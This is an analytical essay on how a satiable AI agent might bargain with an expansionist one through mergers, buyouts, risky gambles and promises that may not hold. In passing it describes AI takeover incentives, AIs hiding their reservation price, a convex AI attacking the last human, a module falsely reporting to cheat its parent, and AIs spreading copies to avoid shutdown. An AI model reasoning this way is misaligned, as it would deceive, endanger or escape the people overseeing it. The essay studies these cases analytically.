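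### The slug and the galaxy

Armstrong bases his own proposal on the observation that powerful agents won't accept a scale that ignores power. In *Gains from trade*, he imagines a slug that possibly owns one leaf meeting a republic that spans a galaxy. If an abstract rule gave their preferences equal weight, much of the galaxy's production would go to the slug. He suggests setting each side's utility at 0 if there is no deal and at 1 if it also controls all the other's decisions. The republic would gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug, so this rule multiplies the republic's utility by an enormous number, and it divides the slug's utility by an enormous number because the slug would gain a galaxy. The republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum of the two utilities.

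The slug is poor but not satiable, since its ideal is a galaxy devoted to making leaves. For a satiable agent, the rule can have the opposite effect. Suppose the satiable agent brings s of the 1,000 units to the merger. Controlling the rest would raise its utility by only about e^(−s), while the expansionist would gain s units by controlling the satiable agent's share. Dividing each agent's utility by its own potential gain and maximizing the sum gives the satiable agent s + ln s units. An agent that brings 500 units therefore gets 506, although the extra 6 are practically worthless to it and the expansionist is worse off than with no deal. An agent that brings half a unit gets nothing, and its utility falls from 39% of the maximum to zero.

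Wei Dai raised the first of these problems in a comment on the proposal. In his example, two people own one unit each, and the one with diminishing returns ends up with 1.9 of the two units. He also noted that if both utilities are linear, whoever brings slightly more gets everything. Armstrong replied that the agents could restrict the rule to deals that leave neither side worse off. He still thought the unrestricted rule would do better on average for an agent that knew nothing about its future partners, but a satiable agent choosing a merger partner would presumably know something about that partner.

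All of these calculations assume a finite pool. If there is no limit to what the merged agent might obtain, the range rule fails because the linear utility has no maximum. Variance can still work if very large outcomes are improbable enough to keep it finite. Nash's and Armstrong's rules need limits only on what is at stake in the deal, but they also fail if the deal includes a gamble with infinite expected value. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* says there is little hope of reasonable guarantees about total welfare when utilities are unbounded.

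### What risk does to the bargain

A large enough prize removes the protection that the y/1,000 scale seemed to give the bounded goal. The scale looked safe because 1,000 units could never be worth more than one point to the linear goal. Suppose someone offers the merged agent a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten million units, and it loses everything otherwise. Refusing is worth 0.999 + 0.993, or about 1.99. Winning would be worth 0.999 for the bounded goal and almost 10,000 for the linear one, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning is worth about 10. The merged agent accepts, and the bounded goal's chance of near-complete fulfilment falls from near certainty to 0.1%.

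At these odds, the merged agent would accept any prize above about two million units, and for any odds above zero there is some prize it would accept. It would also take a more ordinary bet, such as an even chance of tripling the pool or losing it. That bet is worth half of 3.992, or 1.996, slightly more than the 1.992 from keeping the pool. After a win, the next toss on the same terms is even more attractive. If the merged agent takes ten of these bets in a row, it has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of having anything left.

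The agents could have accounted for the large prize when they set the scale, by scoring the linear goal as y/10,000,000. Refusing would then be worth about 1.0001 and gambling 0.002, so the merged agent would refuse by a wide margin. Armstrong's version of the range rule compares whole plans by their expected results, not single outcomes. Under that version, the linear goal's best plan is the gamble, which yields 10,000 units on average, so the scale becomes y/10,000. The merged agent still refuses, but only by 1.10 to 1.00.

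This helps only if the parents foresee the prize. They could let the merged agent set a new scale for every decision, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that an agent which does this can choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They recommend a single scale based on all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely it was to face each one. The choice of scale then depends heavily on guesses about remote possibilities, because a scale that is safe against a prize of ten million units isn't safe against a prize of ten trillion.

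### Fanaticism, and bounded and unbounded moral views

Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe and otherwise ends in extinction. On a view where value is linear in resources, the gamble is far better. They add that someone could hold this view and still accept a rule against fanatical gambles. The merged agent in the example has no such rule unless the agents that formed it build one in.

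The same essay considers a person who divides their confidence equally among three moral views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad things can get, the second limits only how good they can get, and the third limits both. The person must choose between a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of an ordinary utopia, and an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan wins easily if the three views share a scale running from extinction to the best feasible future. On a variance scale, it wins narrowly. A third method, which builds a common scale from outcomes on which pairs of views seem to agree, strongly favours the ambitious plan.

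Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the most plausible methods treat the unbounded view as having more at stake than the bounded ones whenever all the options are better than extinction. If AIs accepted this as the fair way to merge, a satiable agent would do badly. But it might do better than this suggests, because an unbounded view cares most about worlds where vast value is possible, and so should be willing to trade influence in smaller worlds for influence in those. Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* mentions a version of this argument in which a total utilitarian acts as if it had already traded away its influence in this universe for influence in much richer ones. An expansionist agent that reasoned this way might leave everyday decisions to its partner. The satiable agent would be content until an offer like the ten million units arrived, because it would have traded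 away its say in decisions of that kind.

### Protecting the bounded goal

One remedy is to give the bounded goal priority and serve the linear goal only with what is left. Taken literally, this leaves nothing for the linear goal, because B(x) never quite reaches 1. Even the thousandth unit raises it slightly, so the merged agent would use all 1,000 units on the bounded goal. The priority has to stop at a threshold, such as 99.9% of the ceiling, which takes 6.9 units. It also needs a threshold for risk, or the merged agent could keep adding defences without end, like the AI that wants one car to stay red.

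A workable version might require at least 99.8% expected fulfilment of the bounded goal and let the merged agent maximize the linear goal within that limit. The agent would then turn down the 1-in-1,000 gamble. No fixed sum of the two goals would reliably make it refuse such gambles. Refusing this one would require a linear term of about y/9,000 or smaller, and a bigger prize would require a smaller term still. The threshold in effect adjusts the weights to the gamble on offer. The expansionist agent might resist, since it would be giving up every large gamble that puts the whole pool at risk.

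The expansionist agent would give up less if the satiable agent kept a separate holding. Suppose the agents set aside 10 units for the bounded goal, under the control of a system that pursues nothing else, and pool the other 990. The bounded goal reaches 99.995% of its ceiling. The expansionist agent gives up 1% of the total, and the merged agent can gamble with the rest as it likes. One commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed something similar for moral theories, giving each theory its own share of the resources for now and leaving most of the bargaining until people understand it better. However, something has to keep the expansionist agent from taking the 10 units too.

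The agents could also cap the linear term. With a cap of C points, a gamble is worth at most about 1 + C times its chance of success, so the merged agent will never stake everything on a chance below roughly 1.99/(1 + C). A cap of 1 point rules out practically every such gamble. A cap of 10 points still allows one with an 18% chance of success, and a cap of 10,000 allows the original offer. The cap has to be low, but on the y/1,000 scale a cap of 1 makes ten million units no better than 1,000. Few expansionist agents would agree to that without getting a lot in return.

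Expansionist agents have some theoretical reason to accept a limit anyway. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong essay, presents a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that an agent with unbounded utility can be led into an infinite series of bets that each look favourable but together are certain to leave it worse off. As the essay notes, nobody has time for infinitely many bets. One commenter compares the proof to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how the terms are grouped, although nobody concludes from this that there is a largest number. Another points out that bounded utilities also have paradoxes. An expansionist agent could reasonably keep its linear goal and decline infinite series of bets. Even an agreed cap works only if the merged agent keeps to it, and language models given a limited target can drift toward maximizing.

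### Should a satiable agent refuse to merge?

A satiable agent that already holds its core securely has nothing to gain from pooling its goal with an expansionist's. With 10 safe units, it is at 99.995% of its ceiling. On the favourable y/1,000 scale, the merged agent would give the satiable agent's goal only 6.9 units, so the satiable agent would lose slightly even if nobody offered a gamble.

If a satiable agent's core isn't secure, merging is better only if 0.999 × (1 − q) is greater than p, where p is the chance that it keeps its core by staying separate and q is the chance that the merged agent eventually gambles everything away. If there are no gambles, an agent with a 50% chance of being conquered should merge. If the merged agent will take the 1-in-1,000 offer, or ten rounds of triple or nothing, then 1 − q is about 0.001, and a satiable agent with only a 1% chance of surviving alone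 is about ten times as likely to keep its core if it refuses to merge.

An expansionist agent on its own would take the same gambles, but only with its own resources. A merger without safeguards puts the satiable agent's core at risk too. The expansionist agent would mostly gain the satiable agent's surplus from the merger, and it could get that through a buyout instead. So the satiable agent should probably refuse a plain sum of utilities unless it is almost certain to be conquered otherwise.

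## What a satiable agent would charge for its resources

In a buyout, the satiable agent can sell its surplus without risking the core resources it needs on anyone else's gambles. Whether it reaches a deal with an expansionist buyer depends on the lowest price it would accept and whether the buyer has anything it wants.

### Why the surplus is cheap and the core is dear

Suppose each agent holds 500 of the 1,000 units, and x units still give the satiable agent a utility of 1 − e^(−x). Its reservation price for any part of its holding is the smallest payment that makes up for the utility it loses by selling.

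| Units sold | Units kept | Utility lost, % of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 480 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 490 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 493 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 495 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 497 | 3 | 5% |
| 499 | 1 | 37% |
| 500 | 0 | 100% |

If the agent sells 490 of its 500 units, it loses about 0.005% of its maximum utility. If it then sells nine of the last ten, it loses another 37%, so its average loss per unit is more than 400,000 times as large for those nine as for the first 490. The expansionist agent values all 500 units equally, so it will eagerly buy the surplus but stop somewhere in the last ten. Each further unit sold reduces the seller's utility by about 2.7 times as much as the one before, so a buyer that raised its offer per unit a thousandfold would get only about seven more units.

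On these numbers, trade leaves the satiable agent with a small holding, so it is not fully absorbed. The main exception is when a buyer offers to pursue the seller's goal. If an agent only wants a warehouse kept stocked, a permanent contract to stock it could be worth as much to the agent as the resources needed to do the job. The agent might then sell everything and depend entirely on the contract.

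### What the buyer can pay with

An agent that has no use for 490 units has little use for any goods they could buy. The buyer therefore has to offer something the seller still lacks, and the most obvious candidate is safety.

Suppose the satiable agent faces some risk of ruin, meaning the loss of everything it holds. Since it is otherwise almost at its ceiling, each percentage point off that risk is worth about 1% of the ceiling. Cutting the risk by 0.0045 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9955%, would therefore compensate it for the 490 units. So would raising the chance that its project succeeds by 0.0045 percentage points. If the agent discounts the future by 1% a year, getting what it wants about 40 hours sooner would also be enough.

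In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect differences of this kind to keep trade going even in a technologically mature society. Groups will differ in how soon they want resources, how much they prefer our own solar system to distant galaxies, and how they feel about risk. Some risk will remain because even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A satiable agent could trade a large, uncertain claim far away for a small, certain one close to home.

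Tomasik compares such deals to insurance in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten as backups. Her expected utility is roughly proportional to the chance that a compromise goes through, which could be far higher than her chance of winning everything. Only one side has to dislike risk for a deal to make sense. An insurance company is barely affected by a loss that would ruin a customer, so both gain from the policy. Tomasik suggests that egoists could also bargain as a group to avoid the extra work of negotiating separately.

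Redwood Research proposes looking for a payment worth 99% of an AI's best cheap outcome. That payment is close to a reservation price, the least the AI would accept for cooperating. If all the AI's unintended wants were cheap to satisfy, it would have reason to attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was more than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. At 90% confidence, it would need better than an 89% chance. Redwood warns that an AI might not reveal its price, because it might doubt the offer or expect its developers to disapprove of what it wants.

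A buyer that offers safety in exchange for resources benefits when the seller is in danger. An agent whose ten units have only a 50% chance of lasting would rather have one guaranteed unit, which is worth 63% of its ceiling, so it can be willing to sell most of its core for safety. The buyer may even be the source of the danger. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats closely, and they aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them. Where such threats are possible, the high prices in the table protect the core much less.

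### From the reservation price to the sale price

The reservation price is only a minimum. What the seller actually gets depends on bargaining, and here a satiable agent is weak.

Suppose the satiable agent faces a 10% risk of ruin, and only the expansionist agent can remove it, by spending 20 units on defences. The satiable agent would give up as many as 497.7 of its 500 units for this protection, because the remaining 2.3 units, with no risk of ruin, would give it a utility of 0.9, the same as it expects now. The expansionist agent would accept anything above 20 units, so the two could agree on any transfer between 20 and 497.7 units.

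If the satiable agent keeps x units, its utility rises from 0.9 to 1 − e^(−x), a gain of 0.1 − e^(−x). The expansionist agent receives the other 500 − x units and uses 20 to provide defences, a gain of 480 − x. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of these gains, which is highest when x is about 8.5. The satiable agent therefore gives up about 491.5 units in exchange for defences that take 20 units to provide.

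A seller with linear utility would pay much less. Without a deal, it would keep 450 units on average, so it would pay at most 50 for complete safety, and Nash's solution sets the price at 35. The satiable agent pays 14 times as much for the same protection. This leaves it with far fewer resources, but it still reaches 99.98% of its utility ceiling.

The example fits a general result that the economists Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates their finding that making a bargainer more risk-averse improves the outcome for its opponent. In a simple case, an agent whose utility is the square root of its share divides a sum of 1 with an agent whose utility is linear. If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's solution maximizes √x × (1 − x), where x is the square-root agent's share. This is highest when 1 − x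 = 2x, so the square-root agent gets a third and the linear agent gets two thirds. Some AIs might have this weakness by design, since a proposal discussed in Forethought's newsletter would make AIs risk-averse by giving them diminishing marginal utility.

Rausser and Simon show that the result is fragile. Under Nash's solution, aversion to failed talks and other bad outcomes weakens a bargainer, but aversion to gambles among good outcomes makes no difference. Suppose an agent values every unit equally up to 600 and has no use for more. Dividing 1,000 units with a linear agent, it gets 500, just as it would if it had no limit. If the limit were ten, it would get ten. A satiable agent's weakness therefore depends on what it would lose if talks failed. In the defences example, it would lose a tenth of its utility. If its holding were already safe, it would lose nothing by walking away and could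 wait indefinitely for a better offer.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, question the result in another way. Standard theory uses one curve to describe both how much an agent dislikes risk and how quickly extra money loses value to it. They separate the two and find that when both players dislike risk, making one dislike it more doesn't change Nash's division between them. However, their players value every extra dollar equally, so the finding doesn't help an agent that already has enough.

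A cautious agent can get better terms when the deal is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement would. The more that player dislikes risk, the better the terms it needs to sign. If the satiable agent sees a 1% chance that selling will leave it too weak to defend its core, the lowest price it will accept for the 490 units rises from 0.0045 to about 1 percentage point of safety, more than 200 times as much.

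Competition between buyers also helps the seller, but only slightly. If two agents could each provide the defences for 20 units, they would undercut each other until the price was close to 20, and the satiable agent would keep almost 480 units. But having 480 units instead of 8.5 raises its utility by only 0.02 percentage points. If the delay from finding a second bidder would add more than this to its risk of ruin, it should take the first offer. Competition would be more valuable if no defence were perfect, because buyers could then compete to offer the greatest safety.

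### A bet on how much there is

Trade can also give everything to the agent with modest wants, if the two sides agree before they know how much there is to share. Dai imagines Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Both think there is an even chance that the universe can support at least 3^^^3 computing operations, a number far too large to write out. Otherwise, it can support only about 10^120.

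They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be the smaller kind, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger kind. Eve comes out $450,000 ahead on average. Tom is also happy with the deal, because he has so much more at stake in the larger universe that he will give up a lot of money in the smaller one for extra influence there. Dai's best guess was that our universe is the smaller kind, in which case Eve would get Tom's $1 million.

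Eve isn't strictly satiable, since she would like another million dollars. A satiable agent would gain from such a bet only if scarcity threatened its core. Suppose a satiable agent and an expansionist will each receive 500 units if resources are plentiful and 2 if they are scarce, with equal chances. The satiable agent could agree to give the expansionist 490 units if resources are plentiful, in exchange for the expansionist's 2 units if they are scarce. The satiable agent would then hold all 4 units under scarcity. This trade raises the satiable agent's expected utility from 0.93 to 0.99 and the expansionist's expected holding from 251 units to 495.

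The agents have to make the bet before either knows the answer. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded to act as though it had already made such a bet, and an expansionist agent that never signed a contract would have an obvious motive to refuse. A satiable agent that wants this kind of insurance should therefore probably sign a contract for it early.

### Agents that want more the more they have

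*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, describes a similar bet between two friends, Amicus and Vespasian. Amicus is concave, meaning that he values each further unit less than the last, as satiable agents do. Vespasian is convex and values each further unit more than the last, which makes him greedier than an expansionist agent with linear utility. Both men will receive the same amount of gold, either 10 or 40 with equal probability. They agree that Vespasian will give some of his gold to Amicus if they receive 10 each, and that Amicus will give the same amount to Vespasian if they receive 40 each.

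Suppose Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold, Vespasian's is the square of his, and the agreed amount is 10. Amicus then has all 20 gold when they are poor, and Vespasian has 50 of the 80 when they are rich. Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.97, and Vespasian's rises from 850 to 1,250.

A convex neighbour can still be much more dangerous than a linear one. In another of the essay's stories, an AI whose utility doubles with every extra unit has taken the whole Earth except for one townhouse, where the last human is protected by a bomb that would destroy everything the AI could ever reach. The AI's best plan for seizing the house has about a 1 in 80 billion chance of working. It attacks anyway, because the extra space would multiply its utility by far more than 80 billion. The bomb destroys them both. So even a nearly perfect deterrent does not make a small holding safe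 from such a neighbour.

One commenter thinks the human should have offered the AI a lottery with slightly better odds of getting the house than an attack would give it. If the AI lost, it would give back the world and shut down. The AI should accept, so the human would almost certainly regain the whole planet while taking only a tiny risk of losing one house. The human would need some way to make the AI honour the result, though, because an AI that has lost the lottery has little reason to shut down.

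Dai suggests in a comment that convex agents could settle matters among themselves in the same way, by tossing a coin weighted by their relative power and giving the winner everything. Volij and Winter report that Nash's solution is similar for two people who enjoy risk and have a dollar to divide, with each getting an even chance of the whole dollar. Another commenter expects powerful convex agents to be rare, because nearly all convex agents will have gambled everything away. According to the essay, most agents are also likely to be concave, because they tend to complete their best projects first. But the essay adds that developers might accidentally produce a convex agent by heavily rewarding a learning system for small, late improvements.

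### Leftover wants

If satiable agents sell their surplus, most resources should end up with agents that have a use for them. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about people. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of each extra dollar on wants that are easy to satisfy and a larger share on wants that satiate slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore expect most of the universe's resources to go toward the preferences that satiate most slowly, provided that people decide deliberately how to use the resources.

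Those preferences can be self-interested. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Someone might also want larger works of art than a rival has. No fixed amount of resources would satisfy that wish, and selling resources to the rival would help the rival make larger works.

By the same reasoning, easily satisfied views take few resources to accommodate. Suppose most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly the best future they can imagine. Forethought recommends setting aside the small share of resources needed to satisfy such easily satisfied views.

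However, agents may have wants that show only once they are rich. Forethought points out that people who bargained today might be satisfied once they had the goods they tire of quickly. If they were already very rich, they would have those goods, and any remaining want that grew in proportion to resources would mostly determine what they asked for. The If Anyone Builds It supplement makes the same point about AIs. An AI with many satiable wants and one insatiable one is insatiable overall, as is a person who wants enough oxygen and also wants to keep improving the world.

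How much this raises the price depends on the size of the pool. Suppose the satiable agent also gets a millionth of a point from every unit it holds. Selling 490 units now loses it 0.05% of its original ceiling, about 12 times as much as before but still very little. If it instead held 500 million units out of a billion, those units would give it 500 extra points, while its original goal would give it only 1. It would no longer sell its surplus for so little, and would probably want to buy more units.

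An agent like this was never strictly satiable, even though it looked satiable when it had only 500 units. Leftover wants don't raise the amount needed to buy out truly satiable agents, but they do suggest that such agents could be rare. Evidence from people mildly supports this. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the income their $16 trillion would produce at a 5% return. It uses these figures to question whether wealth makes people more altruistic, but they also suggest that very rich people seldom behave as though they had a surplus to get rid of.

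Satisfying an agent's modest wants could even give its ambitious ones more influence over what it does. Redwood Research considers an AI with motives that are 90% modest, meaning they take little to satisfy, and 10% ambitious. Once its developers have satisfied the modest ones, the ambitious ones are almost all that is left to motivate it, although it would still care a lot about not getting caught. A buyer should therefore be wary of assuming that a seller will stay satisfied. An agent with a single narrow purpose, such as running a farm's irrigation, may well have no other wants, but it is harder to be confident of this for an agent that learned many human wants from its training data.

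### Would it make itself more demanding?

An agent that expects a low price because it is easily satisfied could try to seem harder to satisfy. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analyses two people who divide a single good by Nash's solution and can misstate how quickly extra amounts lose value to them. Each does best to claim the least risk-averse preferences that the other would find plausible. If both claim linear utility, they split the good equally. The agent with square-root utility would then get half instead of a third, raising its true utility by 22%.

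According to Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), when two sides bargain over several goods and both lie strategically about their utilities, they can reach the same division as a competitive market in which they start with equal incomes. This might suit a satiable agent, since an equal income would easily buy the core of what it wants.

Lying won't work if the buyer can inspect the seller's code, but the seller could make the claim true by changing its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI would usually do this only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of the change. In their main story, a paperclip-making AI becomes less demanding by giving its programmers'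 wishes as much weight as paperclips, because otherwise they would switch it off and it would make none.

A satiable agent has little reason to make itself greedy, because it would judge the change by its old goal. If it became linear before bargaining over the defences, it would keep 465 units instead of 8.5, but by its old goal this is an improvement of only 0.02 percentage points. The change wouldn't be worth it if driving a harder bargain made the talks even 0.3% more likely to fail. The linear agent might also accept a bet with an even chance of tripling its holding or losing it all, which its old self would regard as a disaster.

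A commitment to protect the core could be much more useful. Nash's solution assumes that both sides share the gains, but a ruthless buyer might make a single final offer, demanding 497.6 units for the defences, and the satiable agent would be very slightly better off accepting. If the satiable agent had visibly rewritten itself to refuse any deal that left it with fewer than ten units, the buyer could still profit by 470 units by agreeing to that limit. The satiable agent would then end up at 99.995% of its ceiling instead of about 90%. Miller and colleagues describe similar changes that make an agent keep its promises or refuse to give in to blackmail. The buyer could also make a commitment, and if the two were incompatible there would be no deal.

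Buyers would also have to trust that the change was permanent. In the paperclip story, the AI worries that its past self may have hidden a mechanism to restore its original goal, and it searches its own code for one. Reputation might not reassure buyers either, because Miller and colleagues point out that an AI caught breaking a promise could rewrite itself to become trustworthy again, so it has less to lose by cheating.

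Repeated changes to an agent's goal could eventually destroy the goal they were meant to protect. Miller and colleagues imagine thousands of equally powerful AIs competing so fiercely that each must keep giving up a little of its original goal to influence the others. They all end up with nearly the same goals, and paperclips become only a small part of what the AI that started out wanting paperclips now wants. A satiable agent in that position could keep all its resources and still lose most of what made it a separate agent.

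## Whether the deal holds after power has shifted

A buyer's promise to protect the core is useful to the seller only if the buyer keeps it after the sale. Suppose the satiable agent in the earlier example gives up 490 of its 500 units for the defences that would remove its 10% risk of ruin. After the sale, the buyer has 990 units and the seller has 10. The buyer can save 20 units by never building the defences, and the seller is too weak to force it to build them. If the seller foresees this and refuses to sell, both miss out on a deal that would have left the buyer 470 units richer and the seller safe.

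Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon gave it as one reason two states fight even when both would prefer a settlement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several versions of it share one mechanism.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

In Powell's model, two sides divide a flow of benefits each round. They can agree on how to divide today's benefits but can't commit to how they will divide tomorrow's. Either side can use force to secure a lasting share, but this destroys some of the benefits. Suppose one side is about to grow stronger. It would like to buy off its rival with future payments, but once it is stronger it will do better to stop paying. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack before the shift happens. Peace breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides would save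 by not fighting.

If a war destroys a fraction d of everything and both sides are patient, the declining side prefers to fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If d is 10%, this threshold is about 11 percentage points. If each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the 1,000 units, selling 490 units cuts the seller's chance from 50% to 1%, a fall of 49 points. Two agents with linear utility could avoid war over a shift that large only if war would destroy at least about a third of everything.

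But the seller causes this shift itself, so it can avoid the danger by keeping its units. The commitment problem should therefore prevent sales more often than it causes wars. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) also objects that the theory doesn't explain how fighting would solve the problem. A satiable agent that won a war but left its rival able to recover would face the same risk of broken promises again.

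A lottery doesn't help either if agreements can't be enforced. Dai gave the example of country A, which would beat country B nine times out of ten in a war that costs each side $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die to decide the winner and save the money. If they can't, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises from 90% to 99%. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could then seize the compensation too.

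### When the surplus is also a defence

The lack of enforcement would hardly matter if the seller had no use for the surplus. In the opening example, selling 490 units lowers the satiable agent's utility by only about 0.004 percentage points if the buyer breaks its promise, and raises it by 10 points if the buyer keeps it. The agent should sell if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 2,400 chance that the buyer will build the defences.

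The surplus is worth much more if it helps to protect the core. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone attacks, and the agent's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the 1,000 units. With 500 units, its risk of ruin is 10%. With 10 units and no help, the risk is 19.8%. The reservation price of the 490 units therefore rises more than 2,000-fold, from 0.0045 to 9.8 percentage points of safety. The agent should accept a promise of complete safety in exchange for them only if it thinks the buyer is at least about 50% likely to keep it.

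The relationship between the price and the amount sold also changes. Each unit sold now adds the same 0.02 points to the risk of ruin, so a satiable agent that has to defend itself values its surplus much as an agent with linear utility would and won't sell it for little.

### Building things together

A value handshake avoids part of the problem, because no buyer remains to break the promise. As Dai pointed out, the parents can also check the successor while they build it. If they build it where both can watch, and hand over their resources in steps, they may be able to arrange the steps so that if either departs from the plan, the other benefits.

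The final shutdown is the hardest step to design. If both parents are supposed to stop at the same moment, one that stays on gains an advantage. A weaker parent might also prolong the talks to gain strength, or overstate its resources. These risks seem manageable between near equals but not between an agent with 990 units and one with 10, because the weaker parent can't punish the stronger one for breaking the deal.

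A merged agent could also cheat one of its parents after the handover while still following its formal goal. Suppose the expansionist parent supplied the part that makes forecasts. If that part falsely reported that the satiable parent's core was already secure, the successor would send all remaining resources to the expansionist parent's linear goal. Critch's rule, which shifts weight toward the parent whose beliefs predict better, adds another incentive to cheat, because whichever part controls the sensors could make its own parent's predictions look correct.

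Joint construction could also work for a buyout. The two agents could build the defences together before any units change hands, so that the seller receives finished defences instead of a promise.

### Reading each other's code

An agent that isn't going to shut down could let the other side inspect its code. This might help the two sides settle disagreements about strength as well as trust each other's promises. Suppose agent A claims a secret advantage. Agent B could commit to giving A a larger share if a check confirms it. But B might have to reveal its own secrets to prove this commitment, and A would weaken its advantage just by mentioning it. Both sides would probably need to share almost everything, and some agents would rather fight.

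In a reply to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that AIs would coordinate so easily. Their goals might be encoded in a neural network in a form that nobody can write down. A program that can copy itself anywhere could break an agreement and disappear, whereas people have bodies, which make it hard to hide from a government or stay anonymous. AIs might also differ from one another far more than people do, which would make them harder to predict.

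Dai replied that two AIs could combine their goals without writing them down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of the outputs, although they might still have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights. He expected any AIs that couldn't separate out their goals to lose ground to those that could. He also argued more generally that designers can explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did, that some of those minds will be far better at coordinating than humans, and that competition will favour them.

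This is a reasonable argument about what AIs might eventually be like, but it gives a seller little assurance about a particular buyer. Another participant pointed out that an agent does even better if it gets the benefits of cooperation without cooperating itself. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, but the seller needs to know whether such a mechanism exists. One sceptic compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

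Copies are a serious obstacle even if inspection works perfectly. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that an AI expecting its owners to shut it down might spread copies of itself across the internet. They also suggest that copies with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. A buyer could therefore submit one copy for inspection and have another cheat. A hidden copy with only 50 units would have five times as many as a seller with ten. The buyer's code could also change after an inspection, so the seller would have to keep inspecting for as long as the promise lasts, and a buyer with 990 units could stop allowing it.

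### Third parties and sales in stages

A third party can enforce a promise if it can make the buyer expect to lose more by cheating than it would gain. A buyer that would save 20 units by breaking its word, with an even chance of getting away with it, will keep its word if getting caught means forfeiting more than 40. The buyer could leave a deposit of that size with the third party. But the third party must be able to defend the deposit, and as Dai noted, there is no third party when only two agents remain. Reputation also stops restraining a buyer once there is no one left to buy from.

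Evidence from civil wars suggests that outsiders can matter a great deal. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which a change in foreign support for one side was associated with the end of the war. Relying on a protector is therefore risky for a small seller, whose security could end if the protector changes sides.

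The agents might do without a third party by trading in stages. They could divide the 490 units into 49 lots of ten, with the buyer using about 0.4 units to build one forty-ninth of the defences after receiving each lot. If the buyer cheated early by not building, it would save very little and lose all the later lots. After the last lot it has nothing more to lose, so it will cheat. If both agents know how many lots there are, the seller will therefore refuse to sell the last one. That makes the second-to-last lot the final one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier lot, so no lots are sold.

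It is better for the buyer to pay first. Once the satiable agent has working defences, keeping the 490 units would gain it only 0.0045 percentage points, so it has very little reason to cheat. Powell mentions loans and outside aid as ways to ease commitment problems, because they increase what the rising side can credibly offer. A buyer could use them to pay in advance. The defences must keep working without the buyer's help and be able to withstand an attack by the buyer.

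Gradual change can also be dangerous for the small holder. In another of Fearon's models, which Powell describes, one side repeatedly announces a new division of territory, and the other can only accept it or fight. If power changes smoothly with territory, they never fight, because each demand leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and fighting. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, war destroys 10% of everything, and both sides value each round at 90% of the one before. If the side facing the demands has linear utility, it gives up about 1.1% of its remaining territory each round, and 500 units shrink to 10 in about 350 rounds without any fighting. A demand for something like a mountain pass, which would shift power abruptly, could still start a war.

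### Legal protection for AI contracts

People usually solve commitment problems with contracts that courts enforce. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs can't make such contracts under present law, because they are the property of their creators, who may copy, modify or destroy them at will. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it when one with 80% overlap is available, and any promises the first AI made would probably lapse.

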